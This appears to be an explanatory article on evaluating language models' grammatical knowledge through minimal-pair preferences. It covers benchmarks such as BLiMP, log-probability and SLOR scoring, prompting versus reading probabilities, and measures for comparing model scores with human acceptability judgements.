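# Comparing a model's preferences with human intuitions, and what agreement shows about generalisation

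## What is being tested: general rules, dataset artefacts and preferences

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. Developers train it on a large body of text, usually by having it predict each next word, without giving it the rules of grammar. Researchers often test whether it has learned those rules by giving it two options, seeing which one gets the higher score, and comparing the result with the rules linguists describe or with the judgements of ordinary speakers. They also use this check on models that predict human decisions, systems that solve abstract puzzles, and reward models, which learn from human choices between answers how to score new answers. Most of the evidence comes from grammar, where linguists have described the rules in detail and test sentences are easy to make.

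### Two rules for one verb

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with the head noun of its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, that noun is "keys". A learner could instead follow a cruder rule and make the verb agree with the nearest noun before it. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, call these rules AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT. The two rules produce the same verb in most sentences.

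| Beginning of the sentence | Agree with the head noun | Agree with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key … | is | is |
| The keys … | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinets … | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet … | are | is |

The rules give different answers only in the last row, and sentences like it are rare. Linguists use the term "attractor" for a noun, such as "cabinet", that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Linzen (2018) reports in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* that 95% of subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia have no attractor and 0.25% have three or more. A model that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun would therefore get at least 95% of a random sample right.

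The head-noun rule is a general rule, meaning that it also gives the right answer on cases unlike those in the training data. In that data, the subject is often the nearest noun. This is a dataset artefact, a pattern specific to a dataset that gives right answers there without the intended rule. A shortcut is a way of deciding that relies on such an artefact.

The problem also occurs in image recognition. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing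 when the researchers moved the shapes around, which showed that it had learned location. No number of test pictures with the old layout would have revealed this, because all three rules give the same answers on them.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a predictor that is shorter than the intended rule and agrees with it on every training sequence. This definition helps to explain why shortcuts are so hard to avoid. A short rule that fits the training data has a good guarantee of average accuracy on more data of the same kind, so favouring short rules is a sensible way to learn until the data change.

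Hobbs and McCoy deliberately made their training data ambiguous. They generated sets of 12,000 sentences in which all the nouns of a sentence had the same number ("the singer by the dancer sings", "the singers by the dancers sing"), so that both agreement rules fitted every sentence. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on these sets and varied how strongly each verb went with particular subjects. On new sentences with familiar subject-verb pairings and matching nouns, every model scored 100% or close to it. When the nouns differed in number, models that had seen any subject with any verb did poorly, while models that had seen predictable pairings approached 100%. When the test sentences also paired verbs with subjects they had never had in training, only models trained on moderately predictable pairings did well, presumably because models trained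 on the most predictable pairings had memorised pairs of words.

The first test could not have distinguished these models. Failure on the harder tests also does not show which rule a model follows, since agreeing with the *first* noun in the sentence would have produced the same mistakes as agreeing with the nearest.

Psychologists have long worried about a similar problem in animals. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, so their excellent performance (what they did on the test) didn't show that they had the competence (the underlying ability) that the test was meant to measure. Competence can also exceed performance. A fluent speaker of English knows the agreement rule but still occasionally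 says "the keys to the cabinet is".

### Preferences and minimal pairs

In this line of research, a preference is the option that a model scores higher when it compares two, together with the size of the difference. The word doesn't imply that the model has wishes or tastes, and Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) keep it in quotation marks in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. For a language model, the score is normally the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the string.

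The two options usually form a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one respect, with only one of them well formed. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The model gets a pair right if the well-formed sentence has the higher score. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give 50%. Pairing matters because a sentence can be improbable just because it is long or contains rare words. Both sentences in a good pair share those features, so the difference in their scores should come from the grammar.

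However, "well formed" can mean either grammatical or acceptable. A sentence is grammatical if it obeys the rules of a language, as a theory states them. Its acceptability is how natural it sounds to speakers, which depends on meaning and ease of processing as well as grammar. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but sounds absurd. Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly, so they infer it, largely from judgements of acceptability, which is one reason the two are easily confused.

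### From one verb to 67,000 pairs

Linzen and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, gave a network the words before a verb, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the verb's two forms. The network was an LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory of it. As a language model, it chose the wrong form in 6.78% of cases. Another LSTM, which saw only the nouns of each sentence and was explicitly trained to predict the verb's number, was wrong in less than 5%. The language model did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors. A far larger language model from Google, trained on a billion words, was still wrong on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to teach a network this dependency.

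That conclusion lasted about two years. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes how, in 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues obtained high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian from LSTMs trained only to predict the next word. But Linzen notes that even the larger networks of that time made about ten times as many errors with four attractors as with none.

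Sentences from a corpus also contain clues other than grammar. In "the dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", a reader who knew no grammar could find the subject, because parks do not bark. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. They compared whole sentences instead of single verbs, since some violations cannot be traced to one word. For example, "Most students have ever lived here" is ungrammatical because of the combination of "most" and "ever", while "No students have ever lived here" is fine. They also gave the same choice to people online. When a prepositional phrase came between the subject and the verb, as in the sentence about the keys, people picked the grammatical version 85% of the time and an LSTM picked it 57% of the time.

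BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2020), became the standard test. It covers 67 contrasts in English grammar, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. The contrasts fall into twelve categories, including forms of agreement, which verbs can take an object ("Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" against "Rose wasn't boasting Mark"), and where words like "ever" can appear. A script generates the pairs by filling templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words, annotated so that the sentences come out grammatical and mostly sensible. Some sentences are still odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in such a pair are equally odd.

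To check their labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked twenty speakers of American English to choose the more acceptable sentence in a sample of five pairs per contrast. They dropped two contrasts because the majority agreed with the label on fewer than four of the five pairs. The majority verdict matched the label in 96.4% of cases, and the average individual's in 88.6%. A model said to reach "human level" on BLiMP has usually reached the lower figure. GPT-2, the best model they tested, scored 81.5%.

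### Where current models stand

The answer depends a good deal on how the question is asked. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked whether large models could replace human judges in checking such tests. They prompted Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to pick the more natural sentence in 348 BLiMP pairs. The models' picks agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than the verdicts of five-person panels did. Ten open models of up to 9 billion parameters, scored by log-probability against BLiMP's labels, got between 66% and 83%. Prompting alone can't be credited with the gap, because the models and the answer key also differ.

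Model size does not seem to fully explain performance either. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) regenerated all 67 contrasts with controlled word frequencies and scored open models by log-probability. With common words, the models scored about 76 to 79%, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters beat the 8-billion version by 0.2 points. Very rare words lowered the models' average scores by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Accuracy held up on grammatical agreement ("This taxonomy alters these dealerships") but fell on contrasts that depend on facts about a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object.

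The wider literature shows the same pattern. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies published up to July 2025. On BLiMP, the median model scored above 85% in every category of agreement and below 75% in several categories where grammar meets meaning. The best model matched or surpassed individual people in seven of eleven categories. For plain agreement in well-documented languages, the test leaves little room for improvement. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) contains 128,321 agreement pairs in 101 languages, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites an average score of 95.8% across European languages for models with only 125 million parameters.

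Models that score well on one type of agreement sentence have not always scored well on another. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both early transformers, were nearly perfect on short nested sentences. They dropped below chance when the experimenters added three words, such as "near the cabinet" in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". The nearest-noun rule cannot explain a wrong form of "holds" there, because "man" and "cabinet" are both singular, so the two rules in the table above are not the only possibilities. The paper also reports that two models improved significantly when their prompts contained eight examples.

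### The linguist's rule and the speaker's judgement

Matching a rule and matching people are different targets for a model's preferences. In the sentence about the keys, the rule always requires "are", but people are sometimes drawn to "is", both when speaking and when judging what they read. A perfect model of English speakers would therefore make this error about as often as they do.

Marvin and Linzen judged models against the grammatical rule, not against human accuracy. Their participants scored only 82 to 88% on agreement between distant words, but Marvin and Linzen saw no reason for a language model to aim for less than 100%. A model can "beat humans" only if the rule is the standard. They still found human errors useful, because a model that makes the same errors as people may represent sentences in a similar way. So far the resemblance is only partial. *Diverging Transformer Predictions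 for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that most of the models tested showed the basic human attraction effect, but their other predictions were mixed, and many of the effects they predicted do not appear in people.

The standards also conflict within BLiMP. In 19 of the 348 pairs that Tang and Qu examined, at most half of the human judges chose the sentence that the linguists had marked as acceptable. For example, the linguists accepted "James is pleasant to flee from" and rejected "James is apt to flee from", but the judges split evenly. The three prompted models agreed with the linguists on most of these 19 pairs, so their overall agreement with people is high partly because people and linguists rarely disagree.

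A match between a model's preferences and a linguist's rule, or a speaker's judgement, does not show which rule produced those preferences. Bazin and colleagues call it a matter of debate whether minimal pairs reveal genuine syntactic ability, and Linzen recounts a case that shows the difficulty. A network preferred "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" to "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?", as a speaker of English would. But a model that looks only at the previous word has the same preference, because "who is" is more common than "who crying". Researchers run these tests to predict how a model will handle words and constructions that appeared in neither its training data nor the test. How much does a match help them do this?

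## Reading a preference from a language model's probabilities

What a match can show depends on what the preference measures. A language model does not hold a ready-made score for each sentence. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score a sentence, researchers look up the probability of each token that actually occurs, given the tokens before it, and multiply these probabilities together. In practice they add the logarithms, which comes to the same thing:

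log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The vertical bar means "given". A probability can't exceed 1, so no term in this sum is above zero, and an extra token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Many papers reverse the sign and report surprisal, which is high when a sentence is improbable.

A preference is the difference between two such totals. Here are the two sentences about the keys, with invented probabilities:

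| | … are on the table | … is on the table |
|---|---|---|
| The verb, given "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| "on the table", given everything before it | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Product | 0.0003 | 0.00008 |

The first five words are the same in both sentences, so their probability cancels. The sentence with "are" is 3.75 times as probable, a difference of about 1.3 in natural log-probability. Comparing the verbs alone would give a ratio of 3. The remaining factor of 1.25 comes from the later words, which are a little less probable after the wrong verb. A whole-sentence score therefore also reflects how an error affects the words after it, and when the probabilities are close, it can rank the two sentences differently than the verbs alone would.

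Some models fill gaps using the words on both sides, so they have no left-to-right probabilities to add up. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) scores sentences with such models by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the hidden words.

### Messages and errors

Probability is an odd measure of grammar. Chomsky's sentence about colorless green ideas was extremely improbable when it appeared in 1957, although it is grammatical. A slip in a common phrase is ungrammatical and may be fairly probable. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work out when a comparison of probabilities can be informative anyway. They treat each string of words in a body of text as the result of two things: the message somebody wanted to express,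 and whether that person expressed it grammatically or made an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every possible message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if not. P(m) is the probability that a speaker expresses m. P(g | m) is the probability that the speaker follows the grammar, or doesn't, when expressing m. P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s, given m and g.

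To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that each message has exactly one grammatical expression, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages. A string is grammatical if it is the correct expression of some message. An ungrammatical string can arise only through error, usually in expressing the message of a grammatical sentence that closely resembles it.

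One illustration uses the eight strings formed from "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". On Earth, people talk about one particular moon far more often than about several. GPT-2 gave the grammatical strings a lower surprisal on average than the other five, but it also tended to favour strings with "moon" over those with "moons". It gave "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

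The account explains this with a short calculation. Suppose that speakers make an error with a small probability ε, and that the error can take any of K equally likely forms. One particular error then has probability ε/K, and two particular errors have a probability of about (ε/K)², which is small enough to ignore. A grammatical string could also be a botched version of some other message, but this too normally adds very little. That leaves:

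P(grammatical string) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(its message)

P(ungrammatical string) ≈ (ε/K) × P(its most likely message)

The two strings in a true minimal pair have the same message, so P(message) cancels when one string's probability is divided by the other's, however common or bizarre the message is. The remaining ratio is (1 − ε)K/ε, or roughly K/ε. With invented values of K = 100 and ε = 0.01, the grammatical string is about 10,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, a difference of 9.2 in log-probability. This cancellation is the justification for minimal pairs, which researchers had previously defended only briefly and informally.

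If two sentences express different messages, the ungrammatical one can be more probable because its message is more probable. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The first is grammatical, but few messages are about anyone called Cordelia. The second is a slip for "He went to the store himself" or "She went to the store herself", both ordinary things to say. Suppose the ordinary message is 50,000 times as probable as the one about Cordelia, and the error reduces the sentence's probability by a factor of 10,000. The ungrammatical sentence is then five times as probable as the grammatical one. A model with this preference might still have learned how "herself" works.

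The moon sentences are a simpler example of the same thing. "The moon emerge" is one change away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", and the latter has a much more common message. Hu and colleagues count the pair that GPT-2 got wrong as one of seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, so changing a single word does not guarantee that the message stays the same. Agreement tests in general carry this risk. For example, "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" could be a mistaken version of a sentence about several keys or about just one.

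The calculation also implies that, if the messages match, the size of a preference depends on how rare the error is. Since people sometimes write "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model that reproduced its training text perfectly should prefer "are" less strongly there than after "The keys". A small preference is therefore not in itself a sign of weak grammar. The account treats ε as roughly constant, though Hu and colleagues accept that it may be higher for some messages, such as those that need several nested clauses.

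### What the tests found

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for English, and two smaller models for Chinese.

They predicted that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. If probability reflected grammar alone, all ungrammatical strings would have a probability close to zero. The correlation was strong in both languages and generally weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning, which they measured with a separate model that represents sentences as points in space. This is only modest support for the account, because two sentences that share all but one of their words will have similar probabilities under almost any model, including one that merely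 counts pairs of adjacent words.

The next prediction is that differences in people's ratings of matched sentences should correlate with differences in log-probability. If a speaker's rating depends on how plausible a sentence's message is and how many errors it contains, then the difference between two ratings in a matched pair should depend only on the errors. Hu and colleagues took existing seven-point ratings of single sentences, from a linguistics journal for English and a syntax textbook for Chinese. Many of the original pairs were far from minimal, such as one that matched a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". After they removed the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most, larger differences in rating did go with larger differences in log-probability. As predicted, the relationship in English was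 weaker for pairs less alike in meaning, though in Chinese it showed no clear sign of weakening.

Their last prediction was that probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences aren't paired. They mixed the sentences together and measured the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. None of the scores they tried gave an area above 0.75. Within pairs, the same models chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. The prediction was cautious ("potentially poor separation") and would have been hard to refute, but the gap between the two figures does show how much pairing helps.

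### Should there be a threshold?

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) had already taken this overlap as evidence against the whole method in *Reply to Hu et al*, which defended an earlier report by Dentella and colleagues that three models judged sentences at close to chance. They argue that if probability reveals a grasp of grammar, all the grammatical sentences should score above some threshold and all the ungrammatical ones below it. They also point out that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison is already unlike a person.

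Hu and colleagues reply that the overlap is to be expected if a string's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. They also give an argument about length that seems decisive against any threshold on raw probability. There is no longest grammatical sentence, and sentences become less probable as they get longer. Any ungrammatical string with nonzero probability is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones, so even a model with a perfect command of grammar would fail the threshold test.

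The lack of a probability threshold is therefore not evidence that models are ignorant of grammar. Models may still lack a category of grammatical sentences, and a threshold might exist on some quantity other than probability. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, report that a very simple classifier could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the internal representations of 25 models.

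The overlap is also puzzling because, as Hu and colleagues point out, models almost always write grammatical sentences. Their account suggests that some ungrammatical sentences can be quite probable even though errors as a whole are rare. If ε is 0.01, about 1% of what a model writes will contain an error, no matter which errors they are. But a very common sentence with a slip in it can still be more probable than each of millions of grammatical sentences that nobody is likely to write.

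Researchers still disagree about whether it is fair to give people single sentences and models pairs. Hu and colleagues think that a test has to suit whoever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube. Their critics Günther, Bornemann and colleagues again call for experimental rigour in comparisons between models and people in a conference talk, *Of Apples and Oranges*. Both sides could accept the narrower conclusion that success on minimal pairs shows that a model ranks closely matched sentences as people do, but leaves open whether it could sort single sentences into good and bad.

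### Correcting for length and rare words

Researchers who do want to score single sentences try to strip out influences that have nothing to do with grammar. The simplest correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives the mean log-probability. A common alternative, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, also allows for rare words:

SLOR = (log P(s) − log U(s)) / number of tokens

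U(s) is the probability the string would have if each token appeared at its usual frequency regardless of context. Suppose a six-token sentence has a log-probability of −30 and a log U of −48, and another six-token sentence with rarer words has −42 and −60. The first sentence has a much higher log-probability, but both have a SLOR of 3, because SLOR measures how much context raises the average token's log-probability, and that increase is the same in both sentences.

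SLOR began as a tool for a different task. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that in 2017 Jey Han Lau and colleagues compared several ways of turning log-probabilities into acceptability scores and found SLOR the most successful. PenLP, another score, worked better for later models. It doesn't adjust for rare words, and it divides a sentence's log-probability by ((5 + n)/6)^0.8, where n is the number of tokens. This divisor grows more slowly than n, so PenLP compensates long sentences less than the mean log-probability does.

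It would be surprising if one fixed correction suited every model, and Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, found that it doesn't. They replaced SLOR with a version that has two adjustable numbers, β and γ:

score = (log P(s) − β log U(s) + γ) / number of tokens

Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues instead chose the values that best predicted human ratings, separately for each of 16 models from two families, the largest with 30 billion parameters. The ratings covered 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal. People rated "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" near the top and "It seems a cat to be in the tree" near the bottom. The researchers tested each fitted score on sentences they had not used to choose the values.

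The adjustable version raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.33 over raw log-probability and up to 0.17 over SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues also split the human raters into two random groups, whose average ratings correlated at 0.86. For the models that gained most, the adjustment closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and that 0.86 ceiling. The best β was below 1 for every model and the best γ was above 0, which means that SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length. Larger models generally needed less correction for frequency. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at predicting rare words from context, such as the name of a chemical compound in a chemistry article.

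A published correlation between a model's scores and human ratings depends partly on how the scores are corrected for sentence length and word frequency. SLOR can make a large model look less like people than it is. Fitting the correction to human ratings gives a closer match, but the ratings then help to produce that match, even if they set only two parameters.

Corrections that help when scoring single sentences can lower accuracy when comparing pairs. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, mean log-probability and SLOR best separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences when the sentences were unpaired. Ide, Nishida and colleagues, in *How to Make the Most of LLMs’ Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, found that using the mean instead of the raw total lowered accuracy for every model they tried, by 2 to 3 points on BLiMP and 9 to 11 on CLiMP, a similar benchmark for Chinese.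 A good pair already controls for most of what the correction is meant to remove. The two sentences often still differ by a token or two, which can bias both raw and corrected scores. When Ide and colleagues scored sentences inside a short template, the raw total did worse if the acceptable sentence had more tokens than its partner, and PenLP, a corrected score, did worse if it had fewer.

### Asking the model in words

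A researcher can read a language model's preference directly from its probabilities or ask it a question, as most users do. In Hu and Levy's example, the direct method gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are". The other method quotes those words in a question about which word is most likely to come next. If a model did the second task perfectly, the probabilities would be the same. But the second task depends on the model's ability to interpret the question and report on a quoted sentence, as well as on its grammatical ability.

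In 2023 Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it questions, using six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. The tasks ranged from predicting a word to judging whether something was "a good sentence of English". Reading the probabilities nearly always gave better results. The further a question was from simple word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar. They also suggested that the probabilities might correspond to a model's competence and its answers to its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected any such distinction, arguing that more time and resources would not help a language model recover from its mistakes.

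Some newer results support reading a model's preferences from its probabilities rather than from its answers to questions. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison on English minimal pairs. Models that were trained further after the initial word prediction, as chatbots are, kept grammatical knowledge that they failed to express in chat. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked whether a model's answers about sentences reflect its own probabilities. Because models with similar training give similar probabilities, they checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than a near-identical model would. They found no such self-knowledge, and they warn against treating answers to questions as a record of what a model has learned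 about language.

But questions no longer always underestimate models. Ide and colleagues asked about each sentence of a pair separately ("Is the following sentence grammatically acceptable?") and chose the one for which "Yes" was more probable relative to "No". On BLiMP, this was the best of nine methods for five of six models. It raised the accuracy of the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions from 77.1% with raw log-probability to 88.9%, but lowered that of the version without this training from 79.6% to 73.6%. The benefit therefore depends on a model's ability to handle questions, as Hu and Levy would expect. On the Chinese benchmark, raw log-probability was still more accurate than the question for five of six models.

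Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Models tend to answer "Yes" whatever the sentence. When Hu and Levy asked about single sentences, they required "Yes" to be more probable than "No" for the grammatical sentence and less probable for the ungrammatical one, so this bias counted as error. Ide and colleagues applied the logic of minimal pairs to answers instead of strings. They only compared the probability of "Yes" between the two sentences, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

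Another way to avoid the bias is to show the model both sentences and ask which is better. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) does this, averaging over different orders of presentation. It recommends asking because probabilities often don't predict how a model judges grammar when asked, and because companies limit access to the probabilities of closed models. But in eleven of twelve comparisons by Ide and colleagues, models did worse when choosing between sentences labelled A and B than when answering yes or no about each, partly because they tended to pick one of the letters.

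The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on what comes before it. Ide and colleagues placed the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" in front of each sentence and measured the log-probability of the whole text. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, in one case by more than six points. This makes it hard to treat the probability of a bare sentence as the model's competence and the results of other methods as mere performance. Each method produces a different performance, and a low score on one may be due to the method.

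Ide and colleagues also found that, for most models, the yes-or-no question worked better on subject-verb agreement, while the added words worked better on quantifiers such as "all" and "every". A majority vote combining the two methods scored 90.2% on BLiMP with one model, 1.6 points above the human score they used for comparison. Both methods had trouble with pairs whose sentences contain the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Across models and both methods, accuracy was 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the rest, while people scored 83.1% and 89.7%. Because the weakness appears with two such different methods, it is more likely to lie in the models than in the measurement.

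## Collecting human judgements and measuring the match

Results from people depend on the method too. A researcher can show them two sentences and ask which is better, or show one and ask how good it is. The researcher can then compare their answers with a model's scores in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

### From intuitions to numbers

In a forced-choice task, people see both sentences of a minimal pair and pick one. Warstadt and colleagues checked BLiMP this way. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) did the same for Romanian in *BLiMP-RO*, with more people per pair. At least 50 native speakers judged each of 493 pairs, answering the question "Which variant is more natural?" Their choices matched the linguists' intended answer 96% of the time. The participants came from university courses and had a median age of 20, so they were a narrow sample of Romanian speakers.

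Forced choice needs relatively few participants. Vázquez Martínez (2021), in *The Acceptability Delta Criterion*, cites estimates by the linguists Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida that 15 participants, each giving one answer per contrast, would be enough to detect 80% of contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Magnitude estimation, in which people give each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence, would need 30 to 35 participants to do as well.

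Forced choice reveals little about the size of a contrast. Once nearly everyone picks the same sentence, the result looks the same whether the other sentence is slightly awkward or complete nonsense. *BLiMP-NL* (Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch benchmark of 84 contrasts with 100 pairs each, therefore used a seven-point scale. At least 30 people rated each sentence in nine hand-written pairs per contrast. The researchers also recorded how long people spent reading each word.

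Ratings have a problem of their own, which is that people use the scale differently. Researchers usually correct for this by standardising the ratings within each participant:

z = (rating − participant's mean rating) / participant's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's ratings spread around their mean. Suppose one participant has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A rating of 4 from the first and a rating of 2 from the second both become z-scores of −1. Researchers then average the z-scores for each sentence. A drawback is that some people may give higher ratings because they accept more sentences, and standardising removes that difference too.

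In *TurBLiMP*, Başar, Padovani and colleagues (2025) used this procedure with 30 Turkish speakers and 16 types of contrast. On average, speakers rated the acceptable sentences higher for all 16, but by different amounts. The gap was 1.00 for a restriction on question words inside relative clauses and 2.14 for sentences in which the first of two past-tense verbs lacked its ending. Forced choice might have shown near-unanimous agreement on both. Başar and colleagues also found that large models struggled with some contrasts that people judged reliably.

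### How closely people agree with each other

People disagree, so no model can match all of them. In the Romanian data, two participants who judged the same pair chose the same sentence 93.1% of the time. The two best models that Popa and colleagues tested chose the same sentence as a participant 88.1% and 89.8% of the time. These models fall 5.0 and 3.3 percentage points short of the agreement between participants, which is a much smaller gap than their distance from 100%.

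A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, just by avoiding individual slips, so 93.1% is not an upper limit. Suppose that 90% of people prefer one sentence of a pair. Two people chosen at random agree if both prefer that sentence or both prefer the other, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that always chose the majority's sentence would agree with 90% of people. In the Romanian data, a model that always chose the intended sentence would match about 96% of the answers. The correlation of 0.86 that Tjuatja and colleagues found between two groups of raters is likewise a useful benchmark, but not a strict maximum.

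Disagreement between people has a larger effect on finer comparisons, such as which pairs are hardest. Popa and colleagues showed ten pairs about short object pronouns to two separate groups, who chose the intended sentence 97.2% and 93.0% of the time, but the correlation between the groups across the ten pairs was only 0.61. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few slips can determine which pair looks hardest, and we can't expect a model to predict those slips.

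### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose people and three models have scored five minimal pairs. Each number below is invented and represents the standardised score of the well-formed sentence minus its partner's score.

| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Pair 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Pair 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Pair 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
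| Pair 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Same preference as people** | | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Correlation with people's differences** | | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| **Within 0.5 of people's difference** | | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Each model does best on one measure. Model A always prefers the same sentence as people do, but the sizes of its preferences are unrelated to theirs. Model B ranks the pairs exactly as people do, but all its differences are too low by 1.0, which reverses two of its preferences. This constant error doesn't affect the correlation. Model C is almost exactly right about four pairs and badly wrong about one, and with so few pairs, that one error makes the correlation negative.

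The right measure depends on the purpose. The share of matching preferences is enough to check whether a model distinguishes good sentences from bad ones. Correlation shows whether the contrasts that are strong for people are also strong for the model. Using a model in place of human participants requires item-level agreement, meaning that the model's judgements are close to people's on each pair.

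### The Acceptability Delta Criterion

Vázquez Martínez turned item-level agreement into a formal test. The test uses the LI-Adger dataset, which contains 4,177 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, including the pair "It seems that Melissa is happy" and "Melissa seems that is happy". Sprouse and colleagues had already collected magnitude estimates for these sentences, with 104 people per sentence type from the journal and 40 per type from the textbook.

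Let Δh be the difference between people's standardised scores for the two sentences of a pair, and Δm the difference between the model's. The model meets the Acceptability Delta Criterion on that pair if both of these conditions hold:

sign(Δh) = sign(Δm)

|Δh − Δm| < δ

To match human judgements, the model must prefer the same sentence as people, by a similar amount. The two amounts can differ by up to δ standard deviations, and Vázquez Martínez recommends setting δ to 0.5. If people prefer a sentence that linguists reject, the model must prefer it too.

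He tested versions of BERT, a transformer from 2018 that fills gaps in text, and a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Some versions of BERT had extra training on sentences that linguists had labelled acceptable or unacceptable. These are the percentages of the 2,365 pairs that three of the models got right:

| | Prefers the linguists' sentence | Criterion with δ = 1 | Criterion with δ = 0.5 |
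|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with extra training | 94% | 56% | 31% |
| BERT without it | 87% | 66% | 38% |
| Trigram model, scored by SLOR | 75% | 52% | 30% |

Vázquez Martínez concluded that choosing between two sentences is too easy a test, since a trigram model, which uses only three words at a time, can pass three quarters of it. His own criterion is harder, but it barely separates the trigram model from the BERT model that did best on the choice test, so it is not obviously a better test of grammar.

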